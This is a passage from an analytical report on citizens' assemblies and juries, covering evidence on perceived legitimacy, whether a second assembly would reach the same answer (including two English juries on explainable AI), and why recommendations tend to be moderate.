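The most direct test of design comes from Finland. In April 2021, a citizens' jury of 33 people met online for three days to comment on 14 climate measures that the environment ministry was considering. Two months later, Himmelroos and colleagues described the jury to 2,992 people and randomly varied what they learned about it. Some read that university researchers had organised the jury for the ministry, and others read only about the ministry. The descriptions also varied in whether they were told that the members reflected the population in age, sex, education and place of residence, whether they were told that the jury had received balanced information and questioned seven experts, and whether they read a short excerpt from its recommendations.

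Himmelroos and colleagues combined six questions into a trust score from 0 to 10. Information about the organiser, the selection of members and the experts made no significant difference to this score. The excerpt did, but the increase was only about 0.3 points, based on an average of the published group scores.

Reading the recommendations helped, but it explains very little of the variation in people's trust. In the paper's table of results, all the information together explains just over 1% of the variation, and the excerpt accounts for about half of that. The paper presents the excerpt's effect as very large and as explaining over half of the variation, which does not fit the table.

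The researchers also chose an excerpt that was easy to like. The jury had criticised some of the ministry's proposals, but the excerpt supported cheaper climate-friendly food and opposed artificial price rises. Respondents may have trusted the jury more because they liked this advice, whatever they thought of its reasoning. An excerpt in favour of higher fuel taxes would have been a harder test.

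Design had some effect. People who read how the jury reflected the population were more likely to believe that it could represent diverse views and influence political decisions, two of the six questions in the score. But in an American study that Himmelroos and colleagues cite, Már and Gastil found that telling people a panel had heard advocates from both sides made them see it as less legitimate.

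### Is the expense justified?

The Finnish respondents barely reacted to several of the features that organisers of a careful assembly spend money on. A commissioner who wanted only public approval could hold a short, cheap assembly, follow its recommendations and publicise the fact. The Irish figures suggest that a referendum would win even more approval, although it gives voters no organised chance to study the question first.

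Even cheaper methods may also increase legitimacy. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 181 online workers on questions such as the minimum wage. An AI interviewer recorded people's experiences, and some participants then explored a visual display of other people's views and the stories behind them. All participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who had used the display rated the decisions as more legitimate. The experiment was small and did not compare the display with an assembly, but it suggests that people may find it easier to accept losing after hearing from the other side, and that this does not always require months of preparation.

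On this evidence, perceived legitimacy is a poor reason to pay for a careful assembly. But the experiments do not show that quality is irrelevant to the public. The Finnish respondents read slightly different descriptions of the same well-run jury, and nobody read about a biased lottery or one-sided experts. The enthusiasts in Luxembourg did mind when they learned that the membership was unbalanced, and Himmelroos and colleagues cite a later study by Germann suggesting that poor representation can damage legitimacy. Good design may therefore protect an assembly's legitimacy mainly when a journalist or an opponent looks into how the organisers chose the members and witnesses.

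The stronger reasons for the expense are normative legitimacy and better judgement. Citizens deserve a fair lottery and balanced evidence even if they never read about them, just as a defendant deserves a fair trial even if nobody follows the case. Time with experts and a skilled facilitator may also produce better recommendations. If it does not, the normative case loses one of its four premises and much of the expense becomes hard to defend.

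A commissioner who also wants public trust should probably spend more on telling people what the assembly recommended and why. Reporting and contact with members account for only about 5% of Involve's indicative local budget. The Finnish result suggests that even a short excerpt helps a little. Publishing the reasons widely would also partly answer Lafont's objection.

### When the commissioner has a stake in the answer

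Some commissioners have a lot to lose from an assembly's answer. British Columbia's government asked an assembly to review the province's electoral system and propose a new one if necessary. O'Flynn and Sood report that members had to keep the legislature at 79 seats. This ruled out systems that work well only with more seats, including one that might have provided the local representation most members seemed to want. A sceptic could suspect politicians of protecting their own interests, although O'Flynn and Sood do not claim to show this.

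AI companies have a similar conflict of interest when they consult the public about their own products. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* summarises a speech by Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext about experiments with public input at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Chwalisz welcomes the experiments as building blocks, but she objects that the companies control the agenda, often leave out key questions and do not have to follow the advice. She also criticises digital-only formats, narrow samples and the exclusion of people who know little about AI. She asks whether a process commissioned by the organisation it is meant to govern can ever be genuine oversight or is a sophisticated form of "legitimacy-seeking". DemocracyNext also has an interest, because it is looking for partners for its work on AI, but her concern is still reasonable.

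A company could win approval without rigging anything by asking a question to which it would accept any answer, such as how a chatbot should word its refusals, and then following the advice in full. If it asked instead whether to delay a profitable product, it would risk losing money or publicly ignoring its own assembly. In the Irish experiment, people responded best when the final decision followed the recommendation. In Finland, people trusted the jury about as much when they read only about the ministry as when they read that university researchers had organised it. None of these experiments involved a company, though, and people may be more suspicious of a company than of a Finnish ministry.

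Governments also use assemblies to win support for policies they already favour. But voters can remove a government that does this, while most members of the public have no such power over a company's directors.

Some of the risk would disappear if an independent body held the money, set the remit and chose the witnesses, and if the company promised in advance to carry out the recommendations or explain publicly why it would not. The OECD already recommends an organiser at arm's length, but that is not enough if the company still writes the question. If no answer open to the members would have required the company to give something up, its acceptance of the recommendations is not evidence that the public had any control over the company.

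## Would a second assembly on the same question reach the same answer?

An assembly's result may depend partly on which people the lottery happened to pick, even when the commissioner has no stake in the answer and accepts every recommendation. Reproducibility is the degree to which a second assembly, with the same question and design but different members, would reach the same result.

A second assembly could reach a different answer for four reasons. The lottery may pick more supporters of a measure than opponents. Organisers may choose different witnesses or word the question differently, which changes what members think they are choosing between (the framing). The discussion may go differently, perhaps because a persuasive member speaks early. Even if members hold the same opinions as those in the first assembly, they may combine them into a different report.

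### The luck of the draw

Suppose 60% of the public would back a measure if everyone could go through the same learning and discussion. If each member of an assembly of *n* people is an independent random draw from that public, the chance that a simple majority backs the measure is

*P = Σ C(n, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(n−k)*, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

where *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to pick *k* supporters from *n* members. A jury of 18 needs ten votes in favour, and it gets them with probability 0.74. Two juries disagree when one passes the measure and the other does not, which has probability 2 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 39%.

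| Members | Chance that a majority backs the measure | Chance that two such groups disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.74 | 39% |
| 40 | 0.87 | 23% |
| 150 | 0.99 | 2% |

Two small juries would therefore contradict each other almost 40% of the time, even if their organisers did everything right. About half of the failures in a jury of 18 are 9–9 ties.

Size matters much less when informed opinion is lopsided. If 80% of the public would back the measure, two juries of 18 would disagree less than 1% of the time. But nobody knows beforehand whether a question is close.

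A supermajority threshold doesn't remove the problem, because it makes results more predictable on evenly divided questions but less predictable on popular measures. Under an 80% rule, a jury of 18 needs 15 votes to pass a measure. A measure with 60% support would almost never get them, so two juries would nearly always agree to reject it. A measure with 80% support would pass only half the time, so two juries would disagree about it half the time.

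Stratification reduces chance differences between assemblies only if the traits it controls for predict how people will vote. If the same sort of person volunteers each time, two assemblies may agree with each other but both differ from the public.

### When members influence one another

The calculation treats votes as independent, but members of an assembly are supposed to influence one another. An argument that would come up in any assembly and persuade people in all of them doesn't reduce reproducibility, because its effect is already included in the 60%. Reproducibility falls when influences differ between groups, such as when a confident speaker happens to sit at one table. These influences push everyone in a group the same way, so each vote adds less information.

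Statisticians describe this with a within-group correlation, ρ (rho). It is zero if knowing one member's vote gives no clue to the votes of others in the group, and one if everyone in a group always votes alike. For *n* people in groups of *m*, the effective sample size is

*n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

This is the number of independent people who would give an equally precise estimate. The correlation multiplies the variance of the result by the denominator, because each member shares chance influences with *m* − 1 others.

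As an illustration, if the correlation (ρ) between people in the same discussion is 0.2, 18 jurors who talk only in three separate groups of six count as nine independent people. If all 18 talk together, they count as about four. Adding more people to a single discussion hardly helps, since 150 people count as about five, and the formula never goes above 1/ρ, which is 5 here.

That is probably too pessimistic for large assemblies, because one speaker has less influence over 150 people than over 18, so ρ should fall as the group grows. But it means the 0.99 in the table is a best case. Rotating members between tables, a common practice, lets everyone hear more arguments, but it also spreads chance influences from one table to the rest of the room.

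### Two juries on explaining AI decisions

The closest thing to a replication took place in England in February 2019. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, and a patient-safety research centre commissioned two citizens' juries on whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that made them less accurate. According to the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that helped to run the juries, one met in Coventry and the other in Manchester the following week.

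Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a project page from a Manchester health-research centre, describes the two juries as a planned comparison with the same agenda, witnesses and facilitators. According to the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), only the place and the jurors differed. The organisers matched both juries to the population of England, not to their own cities, and tried to match jurors' comfort with automated decisions to a national survey. The exercise therefore tests a new sample under the same design.

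The jurors voted anonymously on which of three imaginary systems an organisation should use in each of four situations (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*). System A was 75% accurate and explained its decisions fully, system B was 85% accurate and explained them partly, and system C was 95% accurate and gave no explanation.

| Scenario | Both juries together (A / B / C) | How the juries compared |
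|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 / 5 / 31 | At least 13 of 18 in each chose C |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 / 2 / 33 | At least 15 of 18 in each chose C |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 / 20 / 9 | Coventry 1 / 14 / 3, Manchester 6 / 6 / 6 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 / 13 / 8 | Similar votes in each |

On the two medical questions, both juries clearly preferred accuracy. One Coventry group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where people need to know that they have won but not the order in which the balls were drawn. None of the 36 jurors across the two juries thought that every AI decision needed an explanation.

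The Coventry and Manchester juries differed on recruitment. A commissioner who had held only the Coventry jury would have reported a strong preference for the compromise, but the Manchester jury alone would have shown no preference. Randomly dividing the 36 jurors into two groups of 18 would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time. With four scenarios to compare, the chance of finding at least one such result is around 8%. The difference could therefore come from chance in who sat on each jury, or from how the two discussions went.

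The results roughly fit the sampling calculation. The juries agreed where opinion was lopsided and disagreed on one of the two questions where it was more divided. However, both juries came from a narrow pool. The organisers advertised for jurors and paid them £500 plus £25 for expenses, and 32 of the 36 came through a job website. The juries' agreement therefore partly reflects this shared source of recruits.

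### When the materials have the same fault

Since both juries heard the same evidence, any slant in it would have affected both. The ICO acknowledges that the choice it offered may have been a false dichotomy, because some highly accurate systems can be explained. It also accepts that the materials arguably overemphasised accuracy and left out information about how robust the systems were. It made these compromises to simplify the task and give jurors a clear choice.

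The choice of witnesses may matter as much. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal-justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from job applicants or suspects, on whom the systems would be used. As van der Veer and colleagues recognise, this makes the scenarios harder to compare. Jurors wanted explanations more in the non-medical scenarios, which may reflect a real difference between the fields, but some of the difference could come from the witnesses. Repeating the programme with a third jury would not show how much, because that jury would hear from the same mix of witnesses.

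The accuracy figures are also part of the framing, since someone who would give up an explanation to raise accuracy from 75% to 95% might not do so to raise it to 80%. In a survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% preferred AI that could explain itself, but nobody had asked them to give up accuracy for it. Physicians also have their own reason to want explanations, because they may have to answer for the decision. The contrast with the juries is therefore only weak evidence of how much the question affects the answer. A proper test would draw several juries from the same population and have a different team brief each one.

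### From votes to a report

The rehabilitation votes illustrate how much can depend on drafting. If the system with the most votes wins, the answer is A, the fully explained one, with 15 of 36. In a run-off between A and B, the eight jurors who first chose C would probably prefer B, because they cared most about accuracy, and B would then win by 21 votes to 15.

Even from a single vote, an author could truthfully report either that 28 of 36 jurors wanted at least a partial explanation or that 21 of 36 rejected the least accurate system. A minister might draw opposite lessons from these two statements.

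Members of an assembly have to decide which ideas to turn into proposals, which proposals to merge and in what order to vote, and these choices could change its recommendations. A deliberative poll largely avoids this problem because its participants don't write a joint text. To measure the effect in assemblies, researchers could give several groups the same votes and arguments and compare the recommendations they write.

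### Wind farms in three Scottish towns

Three Scottish juries gave much less consistent results than the English pair. *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation on Opinion Change* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) describes these juries, which considered what principles should guide decisions about wind farms. Each met for two days in the winter of 2013–14, with 15 members in Coldstream, 14 in Helensburgh and 18 in Aberfeldy. All three had the same question, process and facilitators, but two of the five witnesses were different in Coldstream.

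The researchers chose the towns for their different experience of wind farms, so the juries differed in both their members and their circumstances. Jurors filled in four questionnaires during the process. The table gives their average support for wind power and the related energy policy, on a scale from −12 to 12.

| Jury | Large wind farm nearby | Start | End of day one | End of day two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
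| Coldstream | None built or planned | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helensburgh | Under consideration | 0.4 | −6.6 | −8.2 |
| Aberfeldy | Operating | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

Helensburgh and Aberfeldy heard the same five witnesses, but on the first day average support fell by seven points in Helensburgh and by only one in Aberfeldy. The gap between the two towns grew from 3.9 points to 10.5. At the start it was less than twice its standard error, so chance could plausibly have produced it. By the end it was about five times its standard error if the jurors are treated as independent, although by then they had spent two days listening to one another.

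Thompson and colleagues found several possible reasons. The recruitment company found that most of Helensburgh's absentees had expressed moderate support for wind energy. Of the ten men and four women who remained, only one consistently supported wind power, and that juror reported feeling like "the only one". A nearby nuclear submarine base was a major employer, and several jurors preferred nuclear power, as did one of the witnesses. The proposed wind farm was also controversial, although many jurors had not known about it.

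With one jury in each town, nobody can separate the effect of the place from the effect of who turned up. The result is still a reason to be wary of relying on ordinary quotas. Age, sex and education did not usefully explain jurors' opinions, so balancing those traits perfectly would not have made the three juries more alike. Balancing opinions about wind power might have done so, and the organisers did recruit for that balance, but a few absences upset it.

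The differences do not make the Helensburgh result wrong, because people facing a new wind farm may have good reasons to judge it differently from people who already live near one. But a national government that held only one of these juries would get a misleading picture of Scotland. Thompson and colleagues recommend that juries on national policy include people from a mixture of local contexts.

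### Three assemblies on electoral reform

Larger assemblies can also differ. *When Citizens Decide* (Fournier, van der Kolk and colleagues, 2011) compares assemblies in British Columbia, the Netherlands and Ontario. All three had to design an electoral system, and their members spent almost a year learning, consulting the public and deliberating.

Three citizens' assemblies on electoral systems reached different recommendations. In 2004, British Columbia's assembly recommended the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates in districts that elect several members. In 2007, Ontario's assembly recommended a mixed system, in which voters elect local members and extra seats bring each party's total closer to its share of the vote. The Dutch assembly of 2006 recommended keeping the country's proportional system, with modest changes to give voters more say over which candidates win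 seats.

These assemblies also had different members, but their electorates, staff and existing electoral systems differed too. French (2012), in *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies*, a review of research on the two Canadian cases, reports that Fournier and colleagues explain the different choices by saying members "valued different objectives". That could be a good reason for two provinces to choose differently. But French doubts that any other representative assembly in British Columbia would also have chosen the single transferable vote, or that any other in Ontario would have chosen the mixed system. Neither province convened a second assembly to test this.

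The British Columbia assembly gives grounds for his doubt. The overwhelming majority of members of the public who spoke at its hearings preferred a mixed system, but the assembly chose something else. Staff may also have influenced the result. At the first meeting, the research director gave a lecture comparing adversarial politics, which has clear winners and losers, to systems that seek consensus. Later that day, an observer found members of a discussion group already sympathetic to the consensus-seeking systems. Fournier and colleagues found no bias in how staff presented the options, but they thought it hard to believe that the experts had no influence. Members knew almost nothing about electoral systems when they arrived, so another director with equally good intentions might have led them to care about other things.

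Yet the two Canadian assemblies agreed on the larger question. Both voted by wide margins to replace the existing system, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins, and both chose a more proportional one. Whether they reached the same answer depends on how closely their proposals are compared. Commissioners can probably rely more on an assembly's broad direction than on its exact choice among similar options.

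### Bringing the same people back

Researchers can hold the membership fixed to find out how much a decision depends on the discussion itself. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) did this by reconvening the same online juries on similar cases. They changed the names jurors saw for one another, so jurors did not realise they had worked together before.

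The juries were as consistent as individuals. The researchers had expected them to be less consistent, because earlier work suggested that small differences at the start of a conversation could grow and lead the same group to different verdicts. Part of the reason was group polarization, the tendency of a group to move further in the direction it already leaned, which turned the initial majority view into a consensus. Combining the members' views without discussion gave less consistent results.

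This suggests that accidents of conversation have little effect on the result, at least in short online tasks, but it doesn't directly show whether a new set of people would agree. If discussion strengthens the initial majority, a jury that happens to start with the opposite majority may move just as firmly the other way. Each jury could then reach the same answer every time it deliberated, while always disagreeing with the other. Discussion may have strengthened initial views in Helensburgh, where jurors said the group discussions had backed up their opinions.

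A much larger experiment did use new people in each group. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, put 3,048 residents of Phoenix, Arizona, into 509 mock juries of about six people. Each person first judged a case alone, and the jury then discussed punitive damages, the extra money a court can order a defendant to pay as punishment.

Discussion made the dollar awards less predictable. Large awards became much larger and small ones smaller, and in 21% of cases the jury awarded at least as much as the highest sum any of its members had proposed beforehand. The awards were unpredictable partly because people had no common standard for turning moral judgments into money. In the researchers' earlier study of 899 people, the average judgment of any 12 people about how badly a company had behaved was a good guide to that of another 12, but their dollar awards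 were not. The mock juries, too, could use a bounded punishment scale quite effectively.

Exxon paid for the research, and large companies benefit from evidence that juries set damages erratically. Trial-style arguments about a sum of money also differ greatly from several weekends of deliberation on public policy. But the distinction is still useful for writing a remit, because two assemblies are more likely to agree on whether a harm is serious, or which of three options is best, than on the right size of a fine or a budget when they have no reference figure.

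### How much reproducibility does legitimacy need?

Other democratic procedures can also give different results when repeated. In 2005, 57% of British Columbia's voters supported the single transferable vote, just short of the 60% that the government required. In 2009, only 39% did. Nobody would call either referendum illegitimate because the results differed. Voters had the right to decide each time, and their choice did not have to match anything.

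Trial juries have a similar defence. Two juries may reach different verdicts on the same evidence, but someone has to decide, and a fair procedure gives the parties a reason to accept the result. Abramson discusses the legal scholar Heather Gerken's idea of "second-order diversity", which favours variation between juries over making each one a miniature of the community, because variation lets different groups take turns at having power. This argument works best when there are many juries, since other groups get no turn when a government holds only one assembly on a question.

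Variation is also less acceptable when the stakes for individuals are high. Schkade and colleagues worry about erratic jury awards because people who have done the same thing may receive very different punishments. A defendant who is punished more harshly than another for the same conduct can fairly complain, even if both juries followed every rule.

An assembly can claim the same procedural legitimacy as a referendum or a trial jury, even if assemblies on the same question vary considerably in their answers. But commissioners and campaigners often present the result as "what the informed public thinks". That is an estimate about people outside the assembly, and it is not much use if a newly selected assembly would reach a different answer.

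In Coventry, 14 of 18 jurors chose system B, the compromise, for recruitment. Even if they had been a simple random sample who voted independently, the 95% confidence interval for informed public support would run from about 55% to 91%. For Manchester, where six of 18 chose it, the equivalent interval is 16% to 56%. It is safe to report that 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors preferred the compromise, and their reasons, but not that the informed public prefers it.

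The idea of assemblies as trusted proxies, whose advice people can follow without studying the question themselves, requires that a second assembly would probably reach the same answer. If another assembly might easily have advised the opposite, a citizen who follows this one's advice is partly relying on who happened to be selected. The reasons in the assembly's report depend less on that chance than the vote does. A strong objection to an AI system is just as strong if only one member thought of it, and a commissioner can check it without knowing how another group would have voted.

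### What it costs to find out

The most direct remedy is to hold several panels at once. Planning cells, the German format, already work this way. Česnulaitytė counts 57 processes with 247 panels, an average of more than four each, with an average of 24 people meeting for just over three days. If separate panels agree, the commissioner has good evidence that the answer does not depend on one group of people. If they disagree, it learns that the question is close or that members are interpreting it differently, which it might have missed with a single panel.

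Splitting the same number of people into separate panels also limits how far one influence can spread. With the illustrative correlation of 0.2, 50 people in a single discussion have an effective sample size of about five. Two panels of 25 raise it to nine, and five panels of ten raise it to 18. But a panel of ten can easily have only one or two people on one side of an argument, as Helensburgh's jury of 14 did.

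The panels can share a design, but each needs its own hall, lead facilitator and report. In the cost model based on Involve's local budget, splitting an assembly of 50 into two panels would add about £24,000 to a bill of £87,000, or just over a quarter. Splitting it into five would more than double the bill. Running a second panel of 50 alongside the first would add about £67,000. None of these options need take longer if the panels meet at the same time, but they would need more facilitators.

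Parallel panels with shared materials test whether the result depends on who is drawn, how the discussion goes and, if each panel writes its own report, how the report is drafted. They do not test whether it depends on the framing, because every panel gets the same briefings and witnesses. To test that, the commissioner would have to pay another team to write new briefings and choose other witnesses, which would repeat much of the £15,000 to £25,000 that Involve allows for preparation and design. The extra test would be worth the money on a contested question where the choice of witnesses is in dispute.

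Publishing the materials is far cheaper, requiring mainly staff time and perhaps some fees for reviewers. The organisers of the AI juries put the witness briefs, slides and questions online, and three people with no stake in the result had checked the materials for bias beforehand. Publication lets critics find a slanted question and other researchers repeat the process, but it does not make a second jury more likely to agree.

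Surveying members before, during and after the process is also inexpensive, though writing and analysing the surveys takes time. The Scottish study needed its four questionnaires to show that Helensburgh's jurors were less supportive at the start than the others and moved furthest on the first day. Private votes also show the commissioner how large a majority is before the group agrees on a common text.

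A comparison group adds to the cost because organisers must recruit and survey people who never attend. In an Irish study from 2011 that Thompson and colleagues cite, a control group received the same information packs as the members but did not meet to discuss them, and its opinions changed less than the members' did. Such a group helps separate the effect of reading from that of taking part. Organisers still have to draw another set of members to learn whether the result depends on who took part.

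## Why are recommendations often moderate, and when are they not?

Two assemblies may agree because informed opinion on a question is settled, or because the method pushes every assembly towards proposals close to existing policy. A commissioner who receives a cautious recommendation would like to know whether members considered a bolder proposal and rejected it, or whether the method made one unlikely to pass.

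Wells, Howarth and Brand-Correa (2021), in *Are citizen juries and assemblies on climate change driving democratic climate policymaking?*, compared recommendations with what the commissioners already meant to do in Leeds and Oxford, two English cities whose councils had declared a climate emergency. They interviewed 13 people, mostly officials and organisers. One in Leeds said the results of the city's citizens' jury matched the council's intentions "very very closely". One in Oxford claimed that the council had drafted and approved a £19 million climate package beforehand and then presented it as a response to the assembly.

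Oxford's assembly was less tame than this suggests. On each of five themes, most of its members chose the most ambitious of the three options they were given. Their advice matched the council's plans partly because those plans were already fairly ambitious and the council had set the options itself.

The French government accepted only about a tenth of its climate convention's proposals unchanged. Governments sometimes reject modest proposals too, but such a low rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that assemblies only recommend what governments already want.

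Recommendations therefore tend to be moderate, but with large exceptions. The moderation may come from the voting rule, the remit, the evidence, the people who turn up or the discussion itself, and a commissioner can change some of these more easily than others.

### Supermajorities protect existing policy

Suppose 40 members are considering a measure that could have any strength from 1 to 10, with existing policy at zero. Each member accepts any version up to a personal limit, and four members have their limit at each level. Everyone whose limit is at or above level *L* votes for it, so

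*votes for level L = 4 × (11 − L)*

| Level | Votes in favour | Simple majority (21 votes) | 80% rule (32 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | 36 | Passes | Passes |
| 3 | 32 | Passes | Passes |
| 4 | 28 | Passes | Fails |
| 5 | 24 | Passes | Fails |
| 6 | 20 | Fails | Fails |

With the same opinions, the members pass level 5 under a simple majority but only level 3 under an 80% rule, because any nine of them can then block a stronger version. Half of the members would accept level 6 or higher, so level 3 is well below the middle of the group.

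Now suppose existing policy is already at level 8 and the proposal is to weaken it. The 28 members with limits of 7 or lower think the policy goes too far, but they make up only 70% of the assembly, so under the 80% rule the policy stays. This rule would protect any existing policy from level 3 to level 8, while a simple majority rule would protect only level 5 or 6. A high threshold therefore helps to keep existing policy in place, even when it is much harsher or laxer than most people want.

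The 60% rule in British Columbia's 2005 referendum had this effect, keeping an electoral system that most voters wanted to replace.

Nearly every proposal in the Belgian panel on AI passed by a wide margin, so the voting threshold cannot have removed much at the final vote. It may still have moderated the recommendations earlier, if members who knew they needed 80% support dropped stronger versions while drafting. This effect would not be visible in the published votes, but it could be detected by comparing parallel panels with different thresholds, as long as members knew their panel's threshold from the start.

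### Voting on one item at a time

Separate votes can also remove bold proposals that would pass as a package. Suppose an assembly has 30 members in three groups of ten and is considering three measures. Each measure gives five points to every member of a different group and takes one point from everyone else. If members vote on the measures separately, each fails by 20 votes to 10. If they vote on all three together, every member gains five points and loses two, so the package passes unanimously.

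Voting on measures separately doesn't always produce moderate recommendations, though. Members can approve several popular spending measures and reject the tax that would pay for them, which leaves the commissioner with an incoherent report.

In 2019, 160 members of Germany's Bürgerrat Demokratie, or citizens' assembly on democracy, met in Leipzig for four days to consider whether citizen participation and direct democracy should supplement the country's parliamentary system. According to Dean, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Citizen Deliberation in Germany*, small groups wrote proposals, which seven members and a team of editors combined into 22 recommendations. The whole assembly then voted on each one separately. Organisers had cut a planned session for discussing the recommendations before the vote.

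Dean and colleagues contrast this with British Columbia's assembly, which had to propose a single voting system. To agree on one design, members have to decide what matters most and what they would give up for it, whereas members voting on a list can approve every item without making those choices. Politicians can also easily adopt only the parts of a long list that they like, so the resulting policy may be much more moderate than the report.

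### Remits and evidence

Some recommendations are moderate because participants were offered only moderate options. In *Tomorrow's Europe*, a deliberative poll held across the European Union in 2007, participants considered how to pay for public pensions. They could support more immigration into the labour market, incentives to work longer, a higher retirement age or encouraging people to have more children. Incentives to work longer received the most support, but only out of these four options. Ballangé (2024), in *Should Citizens Trust their Randomly Selected Peers?*, points out that participants were not offered a tax on the wealthiest, and calls this "constrained deliberation".

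Oxford's council picked five themes that it thought it could control or influence, and the assembly's 42 members chose among three possible futures for each. In Leeds, the 21 jurors answered an open question, "What should Leeds do about the emergency of climate change?", and selected their own topics. One of their 12 recommendations was to stop the expansion of Leeds Bradford Airport. Wells and colleagues note that this was not necessarily on the agenda of either the council or the local climate commission that had ordered the jury. Oxford's members would have struggled to make such a proposal.

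The open question led to recommendations that officials in Leeds found too broad to help with specific problems such as insulating homes. One official complained that 30 hours was not enough to cover the climate, public transport, housing and finance in any depth. Vague recommendations are easy for members to accept and easy for a council to describe as something it is already doing.

Balanced briefings could also encourage caution by leading people new to a subject to suppose that the answer lies between the two sides. The jury in Coventry that preferred the compromise AI system for recruitment fits this idea, but Oxford does not. On each of the five themes, most members there passed over a middle option. If balanced evidence does draw people to the middle, the effect is not strong enough to appear everywhere.

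Organisers can also keep a briefing neutral by leaving out whatever people argue about. In a Finnish experiment on immigration, described below, the briefing omitted statistics on crime and unemployment because they were politically controversial. Participants raised both subjects anyway because they were familiar with them. On a technical question, participants may not bring up the facts that a briefing omits.

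The Bürgerrat had the opposite problem. Its organisers struggled to find experts who were critical of citizen participation, and the session on direct democracy had three supporters and one opponent. More than 90% of the members who answered a survey still considered the information balanced. The assembly recommended, among other things, a legal basis for citizens' assemblies, which would have been a real change at federal level. The slanted evidence may have contributed to these recommendations, but so may the views members already held.

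### Who agrees to come

If people who trust institutions are more likely to accept an invitation, an assembly may start out more satisfied with existing policy than the public is. The Luxembourg climate assembly gives this some support, since government supporters were overrepresented, but so were people with strong pro-climate views. Satisfaction with a government can make a group's recommendations more moderate, while a wish for bolder climate policy can make them less so.

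The Bürgerrat's organisers invited 4,362 people, and 250 accepted. They balanced the final group on education and other traits, but 62% of members had the highest school-leaving certificate, about twice the share in the population. Dean and colleagues compared members' attitudes with national surveys.

| | Bürgerrat members | German public |
|---|---|---|
| Highest school-leaving certificate | 62% | 32.5% |
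| Strong or very strong interest in politics | 47% | 39% |
| Weak interest or none | 14% | 16% |
| Citizens, not politicians, should decide important issues | 45% | 35% |

The evaluation did not report trust in institutions, so it can't test that part of the theory. Only 4% of members said they had not voted in the last federal election, which suggests that few were alienated from politics. Yet on the question they had come to discuss, they were more willing than the public to take decisions away from politicians. Here, self-selection moved the assembly away from existing policy. If the same ten-point gap applied to votes on a specific measure, a proposal with 45% support among the public would win a majority in the assembly.

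Self-selection therefore favours whatever volunteers tend to believe, which will match existing policy on some subjects and not on others. The European citizens' panels of 2021–22 illustrate how this can narrow a debate without making it cautious. According to Ballangé, fewer than 10% of those invited agreed to take part, and organisers did not select for attitudes. In interviews with 31 members, at least five complained that the panels were unrepresentative, and a German member asked for more people who were not "pro-Europe". Such a panel might propose closer integration, a large departure from existing policy, and never seriously consider returning powers to member states.

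The immigration experiment offers more direct evidence that people with strong views stay away. Of the opponents of immigration who had a place in the discussions, 86 attended and 97 did not. Those who stayed away held significantly stronger views. Supporters showed no such pattern, perhaps because they expected a friendlier reception at a university.

Organisers can reduce the problem by selecting for attitudes as well as age and education, as Leeds did for views on climate change. Dean and colleagues recommend this for future German assemblies. Selecting for attitudes works only if the selected people attend, and in Helensburgh a few absences upset the balance.

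### Does discussion make people more extreme?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion often makes groups more extreme, an effect called group polarization. His essay *On a danger of deliberative democracy* gives the example of jurors whose individual proposals for punitive damages have a median of $1 million. If the jurors already lean towards severity, the theory predicts that the jury will award more than $1 million.

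Psychologists offer two explanations. In a group that leans one way, most of the arguments people hear will support that side, including some they had not thought of. People also want approval, so they adjust their views towards the group's, or go slightly further in the direction the group admires in order to stand out.

Sunstein's theory is less of a challenge to assemblies than it first appears, because he expects members to move towards the middle when a group contains equally large opposing camps who listen to each other and are willing to shift. The theory therefore predicts moderation in a well-balanced assembly and polarization in a lopsided one. Helensburgh's jury behaved much as he would expect.

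Deliberative polls provide the largest test. Researchers analysed 21 of them, in which 5,736 participants talked in 372 small groups about 139 policy issues. Treating each group's discussion of each issue as one case gave them 2,601 cases. They put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and defined polarization as

*P = S × (average after − average before)*

where *S* is 1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. A positive result means that the group moved towards the nearer extreme. They measured convergence as the fall in the standard deviation, which shows how widely opinions within a group are spread.

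Groups polarized in 45% of cases. The average value of *P* was −0.022, which is slightly less moderation than if five people in a group of 20 each moved a tenth of the scale towards the midpoint. Opinions converged in about 60% of cases, but again only slightly. Groups did not consistently move towards the views of men or of their richer or better-educated members.

The typical participant moved by about a fifth of the scale, but the average changes were small because people moved in different directions. Groups showed no strong tendency to move toward either the extremes or the middle.

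The analysts were studying their own format, in which participants, unlike members of an assembly, never have to agree on a text. They also measure moderation differently. A group that moves from 0.9 to 0.8 on abolishing a subsidy counts as having moderated, even though its view is still far from existing policy. The results are good evidence that structured discussion doesn't automatically polarize people, but they provide little evidence about how members of an assembly behave when they have to write something together.

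The Finnish immigration experiment tested like-minded groups directly. In 2012, researchers surveyed people around the city of Turku and scored their attitudes from 0 to 14, with higher scores meaning more favourable to immigration. They left out people near the middle and randomly assigned the rest to like-minded groups, mixed groups of four opponents and four supporters, or a control group that only answered surveys. The 207 people in the discussion groups met for part of a day, with a briefing, rules and a trained moderator.

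| Starting view | Like-minded groups | Mixed groups | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against immigration | +0.67 | +1.8 | +0.49 |
| In favour of immigration | Slight rise | No significant change | −0.51 |

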